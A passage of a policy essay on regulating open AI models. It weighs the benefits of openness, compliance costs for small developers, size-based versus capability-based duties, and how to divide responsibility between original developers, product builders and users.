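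Open models also let organisations keep sensitive data to themselves. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. Cooley points out that the hospital is then responsible for security, monitoring and content safeguards, and may have no promise from the developer to cover its legal costs if something goes wrong. Some hospitals will reasonably prefer a hosted service, but a rule that stopped a model's release would take away the option of running it themselves.

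Defenders can likewise adapt an open model to their own systems and use it during an attack without depending on an outside provider, which might refuse the request or be unavailable. Communities whose languages are a low priority for large companies can train models to serve them better. Tse and colleagues add that openness spreads power over AI beyond a few rich companies and countries. That benefit is hard to measure, and a risk assessment limited to possible misuse will leave it out.

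Upstream duties can also weaken competition because small developers pay proportionally more. A $1 million evaluation adds 20% to the cost of a model that took $5 million to train, but 0.2% to one that took $500 million. Large companies also have lawyers who can follow legislation and argue for changes. Slater notes that open-source developers needed legal and technical expertise to influence the California rules. If only the largest companies can comply, safety rules may protect them from cheaper competitors.

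One solution is to regulate only the largest developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the requirements in the original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, varied with a developer's size. This approach would protect most small developers, but size is an imperfect measure of danger because a small team can take a very large open model, add a dangerous skill and publish the result.

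It would be better to base the duties on what a model can do after modification. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the frontier in dangerous subjects, to avoid burdening the rest of the open ecosystem. A developer could run a cheap screening test first and pay for a full evaluation only if the result was worrying. Governments could also do some of the expensive testing themselves, as AISI and CAISI already do for a few models. These measures would put most of the burden on developers of models that might be dangerous, though they wouldn't remove it for small developers.

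### Should responsibility follow control?

Another objection is that rules for original developers regulate the wrong people. The founder of Drupal, an open-source program for running websites, argues this in dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*. If someone runs a fraudulent site on Drupal, the site's owner is responsible for the fraud, while the Drupal project is responsible for handling security flaws properly. Similarly, the company that turns a model into a product decides which data and tools the model can reach and which actions need human approval. Those decisions often determine whether the model can cause harm at all.

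He compares this with road safety, where governments set standards for cars, license drivers and penalise bars that serve drunk customers. For AI, he would make original developers responsible for testing and release decisions, distributors for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions and users for deliberate misuse.

This is a sensible way to divide responsibility when a company builds a product for other people. If a hospital gives an AI system permission to delete patient records and the system deletes them by mistake, the original developer may have done nothing wrong. But the principle relieves original developers of little responsibility when someone misuses a model privately. An attacker who runs an altered model at home is both the product builder and the user, and will not restrict it. Although the programmer controlled the modification, the original developer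 chose to make it possible, so even on this view, the developer should have tested what others could turn its model into.

The main disagreement is about when a government should block a release. The essay on dri.es would allow a block only with clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By July 2026, its author had seen no public evidence that any open model had reached that point, but he thought one eventually would. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, both much stronger at hacking than earlier open models, came out after he wrote the essay.

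His caution protects developers from bans based on speculation, but it requires clear evidence at a stage when tests may give only uncertain results. The second condition also makes it very hard to block a release while another developer refuses to cooperate, because a government would have to show that attackers couldn't get similar help from that developer's model. It could rarely show this unless the model under review was well ahead of every other open model.
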